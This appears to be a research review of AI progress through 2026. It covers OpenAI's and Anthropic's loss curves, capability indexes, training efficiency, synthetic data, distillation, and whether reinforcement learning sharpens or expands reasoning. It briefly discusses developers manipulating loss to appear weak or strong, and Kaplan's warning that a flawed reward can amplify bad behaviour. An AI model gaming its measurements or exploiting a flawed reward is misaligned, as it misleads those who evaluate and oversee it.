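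The test text is a bigger problem for the 2026 break. OpenAI acknowledges that it is small, but every model is tested on the same text, so the effect of an unusually easy or hard sample mostly cancels out when models are compared. However, the sample is all one company's code, so it can't show whether the models also became better at predicting anything else. Raschka lists the proportion of code in the training data among the things developers still adjust, and raising it would lower this loss more than it would improve the model in general. Mowshowitz dates the renewed progress to GPT-5.3, and the version of GPT-5.3 in Epoch AI's data is Codex, a model built for programming. That fits the suspicion that extra code in the training data exaggerated the improvement, though it is far from proof.

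The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it but considers it possible. Leakage could produce such an artifact. Programmers copy and reuse code, so later training data may include passages resembling the held-out text, and a newer model would then predict that text well because it had seen something similar. A second test set, written after the newest model's training data ends, would help check for this. If the older models' losses stayed close together on it and the 2026 models' losses still dropped sharply, leakage would be an unlikely explanation.

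Developers could also manipulate loss deliberately. A company could easily make a capable model look weak, as Ivanov illustrates with an imaginary model that never outputs the letter Z. A company that wanted to look strong could train on text resembling the test. Even if everyone measured loss honestly, a limit on it would create other incentives. Anthropic warns, in Lorica's summary of its response, that companies would try to get more out of reinforcement learning and would spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. These are good reasons to be careful about basing future rules on loss, but they matter less for the published curve, because no such limit existed when OpenAI trained the models plotted on it.

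### Why capability scores did not speed up as well

According to Techkoll, METR finds no break in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index that would correspond to base models suddenly improving seven times as fast. Such a change might be expected to show up in benchmark scores.

GPT-4.5 scored about 9 ECI points higher than GPT-4o, and its loss was 0.028 lower. At that ratio, a fall in loss of 0.156 a year would correspond to a gain of about 50 points a year, but the frontier has been rising by about 14. Either much of GPT-4.5's gain came from something other than its lower loss, or the same fall in loss brings fewer points for recent models, or the fall in loss on OpenAI's code overstates the general improvement. There was never much reason to expect a fixed relationship between loss and ECI points. As the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked when the chart appeared, nobody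 had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed another explanation in a December 5 research note, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. Models differ both in how well they predict one token and in how well they use many tokens to work through a problem. Improving the second ability can raise benchmark scores while hardly changing loss. The ECI and METR's index both allow flexible use of output tokens, so they reflect both abilities, and the balance between these abilities has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

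This explains 2024 and 2025 well, when scores rose and loss was nearly flat. For 2026 it needs an additional assumption. If base models improved much faster and the index stayed on its earlier trend, gains from using many tokens must have slowed at about the same time. That could happen if OpenAI moved people and computing power back to pretraining, but it would be a coincidence for the two changes to offset each other so closely.

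Evidence from models that answer without writing out their reasoning gives the explanation some support. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) found that lower base-model perplexity improves this unwritten reasoning. Scores on a benchmark that allowed no reasoning tokens should therefore have risen faster in 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell faster, even if progress on the broader indexes did not speed up.

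The loss may have fallen quickly because OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that two years of research had come together in a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. That is long enough for another large training run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three to four months. OpenAI could have applied two years of ordinary human research and then used computing power it had previously been unable to use well.

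gw presents this as the hypothesis to beat, and it is a reasonable starting point, since it requires no new force behind the acceleration. Averaged over the whole period from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2, METR's two slopes come to a fall of roughly 0.045 a year, about twice the earlier rate and less than a third of the later one. A backlog runs out, so on this account the fall should slow down once OpenAI has used its stored-up improvements. It doesn't rule out help from AI systems in the meantime.

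### Did each company speed up only once?

Progress on the capability indexes did speed up, but earlier. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The second figure covers models up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so the two periods overlap.

Reasoning models are the obvious cause, although the dates don't match perfectly. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that progress on the index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. It also found that growth in METR's time horizons accelerated by 40% in October 2024. Progress in non-reasoning models may also have sped up that year. Their best score rose by less than 3 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then by almost 9 in the nine months to GPT-4.5.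 But the interval around the original GPT-4's score spans more than 9 points, so the earlier rate is very uncertain.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves by how well each predicted later results. On three of four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models made the best predictions. Reasoning models had a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, so the analysis can't isolate which was responsible.

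The fourth measure, based on the programming test WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in reinforcement learning. Only about a year of results predates reasoning models, so an acceleration could have gone undetected. The three measures that did show acceleration consist largely of mathematics and programming, where automatic checking makes RLVR easy to apply, so progress may have been slower in other areas.

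nostalgebraist argues that even this industry-wide break was mostly a change at one company. OpenAI's doubling in 2024 took its models past the others, so its trend became the frontier's. Anthropic's models had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI's beforehand, so after their own doubling in late 2025 they also improved faster and caught up. The rival explanation for that later break is help from coding agents. Nobody offered it for the 2024 break, when agents were still too weak, and if large-scale reinforcement learning caused the first doubling, nostalgebraist sees no need for a different cause for the second. Two separate accelerations at the frontier would have made progress four times as fast as the original trend, and that hasn't happened.

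OpenAI has coding agents too, which strengthens the argument. If agents had doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, one would expect a second acceleration at OpenAI around the same time, but nostalgebraist finds only one there.

But it is unclear from the public scores whether OpenAI sped up again. The table gives annual rates calculated from each company's best scores in Epoch AI's data. The last column extends the later period to July 24, 2026. Neither company had beaten its record from the spring or early summer by then.

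| Company | Earlier period | Later period | Later period, extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12.8 (September 2024 to October 2025) | 21.1 (October 2025 to April 2026) | 14.4 |
| Anthropic | 13.5 (February 2024 to November 2025) | 23.2 (November 2025 to June 2026) | 18.9 |

If both later periods end at a record score, both companies appear to have sped up by a factor of about 1.7. If they end in July, Anthropic's factor is 1.4 and OpenAI's is 1.1. The longer comparison favors nostalgebraist, but a reliable trend should not change this much when the end date moves by a few months. The scores are also uncertain by several points in each direction.

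The timing of Anthropic's first reasoning model is harder to reconcile with the argument. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 and scored 7.5 ECI points more than its predecessor from four months earlier, with similar loss. The start of reasoning training at Anthropic therefore can't explain the change in late 2025. A large increase in the scale of that training could, but then the parallel with OpenAI is weaker, because OpenAI's break came around the time of its first reasoning models.

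dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads Anthropic's scores differently, after redrawing a METR chart that includes several unreleased models. In this reading there was a substantial jump with Mythos, a larger class of model than Anthropic's Opus line, and progress after it was 1.63 times as fast as before. A larger model would explain the jump, and dprkay suspects that Anthropic's use of Mythos in its own research explains part of the faster progress. METR's assessment argues against a jump alone. Neither reading can be checked properly from outside, because METR could publish very little of the underlying data.

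Anthropic's loss curve provides some independent evidence. According to Techkoll, Kaplan wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had produced large capability gains with almost no change in loss. If reinforcement learning were the only cause of Anthropic's acceleration, the company's loss should have continued on its earlier trend. METR finds that Anthropic's loss, like OpenAI's, seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The change is less clear for Anthropic, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. Better base models therefore probably contributed to Anthropic's recent gains, but the loss curve can't show whether those models came from larger training runs, better methods and data, or AI systems that helped researchers with both.

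## How much comes from better algorithms and data, including synthetic data?

Alongside Anthropic's loss curve, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. He added that loss is now a much better indicator of a model's abilities than training compute. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, also reports his view that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations on a single training run.

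Most of the Claude models released in 2026 stayed below that figure, including some that advanced the frontier. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to outside estimates. A 2026 Claude model right at that figure would have used about five times as much compute as GPT-4. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1-fold a year for notable models, which would have meant about a 70-fold increase over three years.

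Replying to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be exceptions that used more. Nesov had earlier guessed that the smaller Opus 4 models used 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but now thinks several of them used fewer than 10²⁶.

Anthropic also has a stake in the argument, because it wants regulators to lower the compute threshold for their rules from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵. But according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said the lower threshold would probably burden Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

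A lab can have a large research budget even if its training runs are modest. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

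*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the pace of software progress as proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Under this model, a company that quadruples its research compute without adding labor makes progress about 1.9 times as fast (4^0.45). An advance that looks purely algorithmic in the finished AI model may therefore depend substantially on the compute that the company used for experiments.

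### How fast training becomes more efficient

Researchers usually express progress in algorithms and data together as a compute-equivalent gain per year. The *Rosetta Stone* paper, by Ho and colleagues, estimated a gain of about 6×, with a range of 2× to 50× across model families. Two other methods in the paper gave 10× and 20×. In a later essay for Epoch AI, lead author Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10× including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

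The interval is wide partly because few models have both known training compute and comparable scores. Comparisons over longer periods are more believable than those between models released close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or 244 million-fold, in a year. Over a longer period, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on the knowledge test MMLU. Ho converts that difference into a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

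The economist Parker Whitfill has raised a deeper problem with the statistical fits. Some assume that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. Suppose that ten times the compute adds 5 points to a capability index, but that companies with ten times the compute also have better methods, worth another 5 points. The fit will attribute all 10 points to compute. If models of constant size then improve by 5 points in a year, the estimated gain will be about 3.2-fold (half of tenfold on a logarithmic scale), when the true gain was tenfold. If the companies with less compute have the better methods, the fit will overestimate the gain instead. Ho accepts that progress could be as much as nine times slower than one of his own papers estimated.

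Even if these rates are accurate, they don't show that algorithms and data dominated. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and efficiency improves sixfold, efficiency accounts for 56% of the growth in effective compute on a log scale. The share is 33% if efficiency improves twofold a year and 73% if it improves 50-fold. But if a company's training runs hardly grow, efficiency accounts for nearly all of the growth at any of these rates. Kaplan's statement is therefore more plausible for Anthropic in 2026 than for the whole industry since 2023.

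### Gains that grow with compute

A tenfold gain every year would compound to a millionfold gain between GPT-2 (2019) and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. Ho finds this hard to believe, because the two models' designs don't look that different.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gains by changing one component of a small transformer at a time, including the optimizer (the rule for updating the parameters) and the way the network represents word order. Most changes improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two, and the combined gain over the LSTM was 7.9-fold. Including published estimates for three things they hadn't tested (better datasets, better tokenizers, and designs that activate only part of the network for each token) raised the total to only about 76-fold at small scale. An earlier statistical study by Ho and others had estimated a 22,000-fold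 gain from 2012 to 2023.

They attribute the gap to a few innovations that become more valuable as training runs grow. In the first version of the paper, as Epoch AI reports it, the modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The second innovation is a better way to divide a compute budget between model size and data. A 2020 paper led by Kaplan advised enlarging models faster than datasets, but DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that the two should grow together. This correction also matters more in large runs.

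The revised paper estimates that by 2023 the move to the transformer had raised training efficiency 352-fold, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold. The combined gain since 2012 is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, down from 2.23 in the first version. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms. When compute grows at its historical rate, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM widens by about 63% a year without any new ideas.

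These estimates depend on a long extrapolation. The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, and the paper extends the trend to 1.3 × 10²², about five orders of magnitude further. Over that distance, a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the result. A straight line through the 6.3-fold and 26-fold results, on logarithmic axes, reaches about 14,000-fold at 10²³ operations, whereas Ho gets more than 20,000-fold by extending the fitted curve. Hardly anyone has tried to train LSTMs well at large scale, so better settings might also reduce the LSTMs' disadvantage. The experiments are good evidence that some gains grow with compute, but the figure of 352 is only a rough estimate of how much.

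Scale dependence matters for forecasts because a gain that depends on growing training runs would shrink if the runs stopped growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, replies that the size of this effect depends on how often a company measures its progress. In his hypothetical example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the gain appears to be 3.3-fold. To exclude the effect of extra compute, the company should also test the 2026 methods at 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that result, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

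The correction is small here because compute only tripled between the measurements, and it would be even smaller over a few months. Davidson is guessing how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the figures that would settle the question. His reply also doesn't justify estimates that compare today's models with a decade-old LSTM. Scale dependence can't explain much of the past year's capability gains either, since, as Ho notes, training compute didn't grow much over that period. Ho thinks better data is the more likely cause.

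### The case that it is mostly data

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that forecasters label all AI progress that compute doesn't explain as "algorithmic", although most of it comes from data. His main example is that Alibaba's Qwen3 is far more capable than Meta's Llama 2, despite having nearly the same design and training setup. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, all close to what benchmarks test. Millidge compares the models to two children of equal aptitude, only one of whom has been coached from birth for a particular exam.

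Scale explains part of the difference in this example, since Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens and Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion. Qwen3 also went through reinforcement learning, and Millidge himself counts RLVR among the few algorithmic changes with a large effect. He calls his evidence "theoretically just vibes" and proposes a proper test that would train models with old and new recipes on both old and new data, using the same compute.

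A year later, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, did roughly that. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one open training recipe and one open collection of text, then trained small models with combinations of the two. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The oldest text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on far more of the web and uses a classifier to pick the pages most likely to improve a model. Patel and Han couldn't compare loss across different texts, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10¹⁹ operations per run, the newer data was worth a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and the newer recipe was worth a 3.7-fold increase.

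The two factors multiply to 44. But when Patel and Han changed data and recipes together, efficiency improved 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over the six years. The gains from data and recipes must therefore overlap, as the architectural changes did in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues. This is hard to reconcile with Patel and Han's claim that the two are mostly independent, which they base on a grid of scores with one run per combination. If both separate factors start from the 2019 baseline, data accounts for 92% of the joint gain (in logarithms) when counted first and 52% when counted after recipes. Data contributes more than recipes in either order, but the margin is very uncertain.

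It is much less clear whether this holds at the frontier. A small model has little capacity, so each poor page displaces something useful, while a large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a developer with a huge compute budget would have to repeat many times. Gundlach and colleagues cite a larger comparison, with 10²⁰ to 10²² operations per run, in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other, although the cited study reported a tenfold gain for its own new dataset.

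Patel and Han add that efficiency is the wrong measure of much model research because its main achievement was to keep very large training runs from failing. Improvements in algorithms and data also overlap. For example, UltraFineWeb is better data because it was made with a better filter, which is an algorithm.

### How developers make training data

Almost all the corpora in that experiment were selections from the web, and Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data. Leading companies use synthetic data heavily and produce it in four main ways.

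In distillation, a developer gives a strong model, the teacher, a large set of questions and records its answers, usually with the reasoning written out. A second model, the student, learns to predict those answers token by token. If the developer controls the teacher, the student can also learn from the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token, which carry more information than the chosen token alone. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute.

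A model can generate its own training data when its answers can be verified. It attempts each problem many times, a verifier checks the results, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the attempts that passed. The improved model then attempts harder problems. If the verifier checks only the final answer, it will also pass some attempts that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

In **rewriting**, a model restates an existing document, for example by turning a rambling forum thread about remainders into a short lesson with exercises. The facts come from the document, so the rewriting model doesn't need to know them, though it may introduce errors. The model trained on the results gets the same content in several forms, including the question-and-answer form in which people will later use it.

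**Producing tasks and environments.** For reinforcement learning, developers need problems and ways to check solutions more than they need the solutions themselves. A model can insert a bug into a working program and keep the result as a task only if the program's tests fail with the bug and pass without it. Companies also build working copies of websites, browsers and file systems where agents can practice. Millidge mentions near-perfect replicas of Airbnb and Amazon. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of such environments. It also reports Kaplan's warning that a single badly designed reward is dangerous because heavy training can amplify the bad behavior it encourages.

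### When synthetic data can exceed its source

It may seem that a model can't learn anything from text it wrote itself. For unselected text this is true on average. Training on a text x moves the model's parameters θ in the direction that makes x more probable. Averaged over everything the model might write, in proportion to how likely it is to write it, those movements cancel:

$$\sum_x p_\theta(x)\,\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_x p_\theta(x) = 0$$

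The second sum adds up the probabilities of all possible texts, so it is always 1, whatever the parameters are. Any particular batch of samples will still move the model a little, but only at random.

A verifier breaks this balance, because the texts that pass are no longer typical of the model. If a fraction q of attempts pass, then selecting them adds

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{q} \text{ bits}$$

of information. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution differs from another, between the attempts that passed and all the attempts. If one attempt in 64 passes, keeping it adds 6 bits. If every attempt passes, the verifier adds nothing.

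Six bits is very little information compared with a solution of several thousand tokens. The model wrote all of those tokens, and the verifier only identified which attempt to imitate. The method therefore depends on the model succeeding occasionally, and hard problems take many attempts. Ten bits of selection takes 1,024 attempts on average, and a problem the model never solves yields no data.

Verifier errors also matter most on hard problems. Suppose that one attempt in 64 is correct and the verifier accepts 1% of the incorrect ones. Then 39% of the solutions it accepts will be wrong. If the model were right half the time, only 1% would be wrong.

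Useful information in synthetic data can also come from tools, documents and extra inference compute. A code interpreter can supply a result that the model couldn't have worked out, and a source document can supply facts. With extra compute, a model may reliably solve a problem using 20,000 reasoning tokens that it rarely solves using 2,000. A developer can then train it on short solutions that agree with the long ones. The trained model does better than the original at the same token budget, so this counts as a gain in core reasoning, even though it began as longer thinking.

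### Model collapse

Repeatedly training models on unselected model output makes them worse. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next copy on that model's output, and continued for several generations. The text got steadily worse until it was nonsense. They called this model collapse.

When each generation of a model is trained on the previous generation's output, rare content disappears first. If a phrase has a probability of one in a thousand and the model writes a thousand samples, there is a 37% chance that the phrase appears in none of them. The next generation then has no example to learn from and can't easily pass the phrase on, so the loss is usually permanent. Errors also accumulate, because each generation is trained on its predecessor's mistakes.

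Developers, however, normally keep their real data and add synthetic data to it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, also from 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared this practice with replacing the data at each generation. They could calculate the error exactly for linear regression, a simple statistical model. When the data is replaced, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times the original after ten. When the data accumulates, the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the original. In their experiments with small language models, too, the models got worse only when the data was replaced. Shumailov and colleagues had also found much milder damage when they kept 10% of the original text.

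Collapse is therefore a reason to keep real text and filter synthetic text, but it doesn't show that synthetic data can't help. In 2025, Feiyang Kang and colleagues tested whether it does by training more than a thousand models on different mixtures. Rewritten web text alone was no better than ordinary web text. But a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast when the data budget was large. Training only on textbooks that a model wrote from scratch led to higher loss on many kinds of text. Generators with more than about 8 billion parameters weren't reliably better than smaller ones, which suggests that the benefit came more from the text's new form than from the generator's knowledge.

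These results fit the argument about information, since the rewritten text was based on real documents and the textbooks came only from the model. They don't show how far developers can stretch a limited supply of good text. Patel and Han list that among the questions they most want answered, and they ask in particular whether rewriting a small, excellent collection works better than training on it several times.

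### What a student's gain says about the frontier

Distillation produces the most dramatic results of the four methods. DeepSeek tested it directly in its January 2025 paper on R1, using two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters. It trained one copy with reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. It fine-tuned the other, without reinforcement learning, on about 800,000 examples prepared largely with R1.

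| Benchmark | 32B, reinforcement learning only | 32B, distilled from R1 | R1 (teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest math) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The distilled copy scored much higher, and it was much cheaper to make once R1 existed. But the comparison doesn't show how much reinforcement learning can achieve at this size. Two months later Alibaba released QwQ-32B, built on the same family of base models with further reinforcement learning, and reported 79.5% on the same AIME. Alibaba had started from a model with some prior fine-tuning, so that score didn't come from reinforcement learning alone.

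The student also stayed below its teacher on all three tests, as usually happens when a student only imitates. In *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, the small model overtook its teacher, but only after reinforcement learning gave it a verifier to learn from. Ho's related point about measurement is that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached, but doesn't let the developer of the best model go higher with the same compute.

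Estimates can overstate the efficiency of distilled models because analysts usually count only the student's training compute. Suppose a teacher took 10²⁶ operations to train, and a student took 10²⁴ to match what would otherwise have needed 10²⁵. The student looks ten times as efficient, but the two models together used about ten times as much compute as the ordinary route. Distillation still saves compute if the teacher already exists, which helps explain how DeepSeek and others have caught up so quickly. Some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find fast progress, so distillation can't account for all of it.

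Leading companies can distill from their own larger models, so the use of distillation doesn't clearly separate followers from the frontier. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5, and Nesov suspects that Claude Opus 4.8 learned from the larger Mythos 5. If Nesov is right, some of the Claude models trained with under 10²⁶ operations relied on a teacher that may have used more, and their low training compute overstates how much Anthropic's algorithms have improved.

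## Does reinforcement learning teach new reasoning or bring out what the model already had?

A distilled model can learn a method from its teacher that it would never have found alone. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has no teacher, so it isn't obvious that RLVR can add anything new. Some researchers think it mainly "sharpens" a model, making it more likely to produce solutions it could already produce occasionally. Others think it can enable a model to solve problems it previously couldn't solve at all.

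### How the training works

Most of the published experiments use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close variant. For each problem x, the model writes a group of G answers. A verifier gives answer i a reward rᵢ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer, which measures how well it did compared with the rest of its group:

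$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of its rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The update moves the model's parameters θ in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where π is the probability that the model gives to answer yᵢ. Answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative one become less probable. Most versions also limit how far a single update can move the model.

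Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the contest question about 1,729, and two of them reach the correct answer of 80. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. A correct answer gets a larger advantage when it is rarer, so if only one attempt had been correct, its advantage would have been 2.65.

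If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all eight succeed. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, calculate how often a group contains both successes and failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance is

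$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

The chance that a group of eight attempts includes both a success and a failure is 99% when the model solves the problem half the time, 15% when it solves it 2% of the time, and 0.8% when it solves it once in a thousand attempts. Even if the success rate is zero, training on other problems may make a first success possible.

### Testing for new abilities with repeated attempts

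Researchers look for new abilities by giving the base model and the trained model many attempts at the same problems and comparing their pass@k. The invented figures below show how the comparison can reverse.

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Mean pass@1 | Mean pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

On a single attempt, the trained model is almost three times as likely to succeed. But the base model has only a 0.6% chance of failing problem B 256 times in a row, so with that many attempts it almost always solves both problems, while the trained model can solve only A. In this example, the base model overtakes the trained model at seven attempts.

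Training can make the model worse at B because both problems depend on the same parameters. Suppose A needs algebra and B needs a geometric construction that the model rarely tries. Rewards from A make the model more likely to use algebra on every problem. Rewards from B can counteract this only when at least one attempt in a group succeeds, which at first happens in 15% of groups. As the model tries the construction less often, rewards from B become rarer and eventually stop.

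If RL had instead raised B from 0% to 20%, pass@256 would have gone up, as it should when RL expands what a model can solve. But 256 failed attempts don't prove that the success rate is zero. Cai and colleagues point out that they are compatible with a rate of up to about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. So the test can show that a problem has come within reach of a given number of attempts, but not that the base model could never have solved it.

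### The case for sharpening

The best-known evidence is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared open models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. Most were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better on single attempts, but the base models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva math benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts kept falling.

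Base models could solve nearly every problem that their RL-trained versions could. Given many attempts, the trained models solved fewer problems than their base models, and less varied output explained only part of that gap. When Yue and colleagues made a trained model's answers as random as the base model's, it did slightly better with many attempts but still solved fewer problems than the base model. A distilled model, by contrast, stayed well above its base model at every number of attempts tested, as one would expect if the teacher had supplied new methods.

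They also argue that the trained models' solutions were already likely under the base model, which gave them low perplexity. This evidence is weaker because it covers only two problems and because perplexity is an average over tokens, which can hide a single decisive step. Suppose a solution of 1,000 tokens contains one step that the base model would take once in 10,000 tries. That step raises the perplexity by less than 1%, yet the base model would almost never produce the solution.

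Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, repeated the pass@k comparison with Qwen3-14B on 30 problems. RL raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points. With 64 attempts, the base model solved 20 problems and the trained model solved 19. A difference of one problem is no evidence of narrowing, and training that raises pass@1 so little is a weak test of heavier training. Verma puts more weight on the ten problems the base model missed, none of which the trained model solved. But even if RL had made one in five such problems solvable, a sample of ten would have an 11% chance of including none of them. Verma calls the result decisive for his setup but leaves open whether much longer training on more varied tasks would expand a model's abilities.

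Verma also looked at which tokens' probabilities RL had changed. He had the base model continue 32 math problems, always choosing its most likely next token, and compared the probabilities that the base and RL-trained models gave to the resulting 2,048 tokens. The half of the tokens where the base model had been less certain accounted for 99.8% of the change. This fits the idea that RL settles choices the model was already unsure about, but part of the pattern is arithmetic, since a token with a probability of 99.9% can hardly become more likely.

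Sharpening can still produce large gains. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) showed this in *Select and Improve* with a small Qwen model and an invented number system. In some problems, the model was given a starting number and a list of operations and had to find the result. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. They fine-tuned one copy of the model to reason forward, another to reason backward, and a third to use either method at random. All three copies got about 80% of the short problems right.

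The researchers then applied RL with longer problems. The forward-only copy got stuck at about 60% and the backward-only copy at about 50%, while the copy that knew both methods learned which one suited which kind of problem and reached at least 95%. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method emerge in any copy. RL's results therefore depended on what the copies had learned in earlier training, though learning to choose between two known methods was enough to make a mediocre solver nearly perfect.

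### The case for expansion

Outsiders rarely know what text a base model has learned from, which makes it hard to tell whether a skill is new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch. Each had 100 million parameters and learned from 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems, such as working out how many animals a zoo has. The pretraining problems took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. Zhang and colleagues then trained the models with GRPO on problems of various lengths, and counted a solution as correct only if every step and the answer were right.

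On problems of the lengths seen in pretraining, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, so it sharpened existing ability. On longer problems, training on those with 11 to 14 operations also raised pass@128, even for problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain in pass@128 was 42%. Gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard. Zhang and colleagues describe the useful problems as lying at the model's "edge of competence", where it fails on most attempts but not all. This fits the GRPO formula, in which only problems with mixed results give a training signal.

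This is good evidence that RL can extend a skill, but the extended skill is only modestly different in kind, because the longer problems just chain together more of the same four arithmetic operations.

*KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, reports expansion in a more realistic setting. Databricks trained an open model, GLM 4.5 Air, to search collections of documents and answer questions about them, using its own RL algorithm instead of GRPO. On a task that involved writing biomedical reports, a single attempt by the model after three rounds of training scored as well as the untrained model's best of eight. The better of two attempts beat the untrained model's best of sixteen.

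But the comparison stops at 16 attempts, and the base models in the experiments by Yue and colleagues often needed tens or hundreds to catch up. A second result from *KARL* has a similar weakness. Of the search questions that the untrained model failed in all 16 attempts, the trained model solved 37.2% at least once. The untrained model would also solve some of these questions if it had another 16 attempts. A model that solves a question 3% of the time has a 61% chance of failing 16 times in a row, and a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 16. Running the untrained model again on the questions it failed would show how much of the 37.2% is luck.

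Another Databricks experiment is harder to explain as luck. During a long search, the agent has to summarize its findings so far to save space. When the untrained model did the searching but the trained model wrote these summaries, accuracy rose from 44% to 54%. RL had made the model better at summarizing, and this helped even when another model did the searching. The trained agent also retrieved 37% more distinct documents on the same benchmark, so its searches had become more varied.

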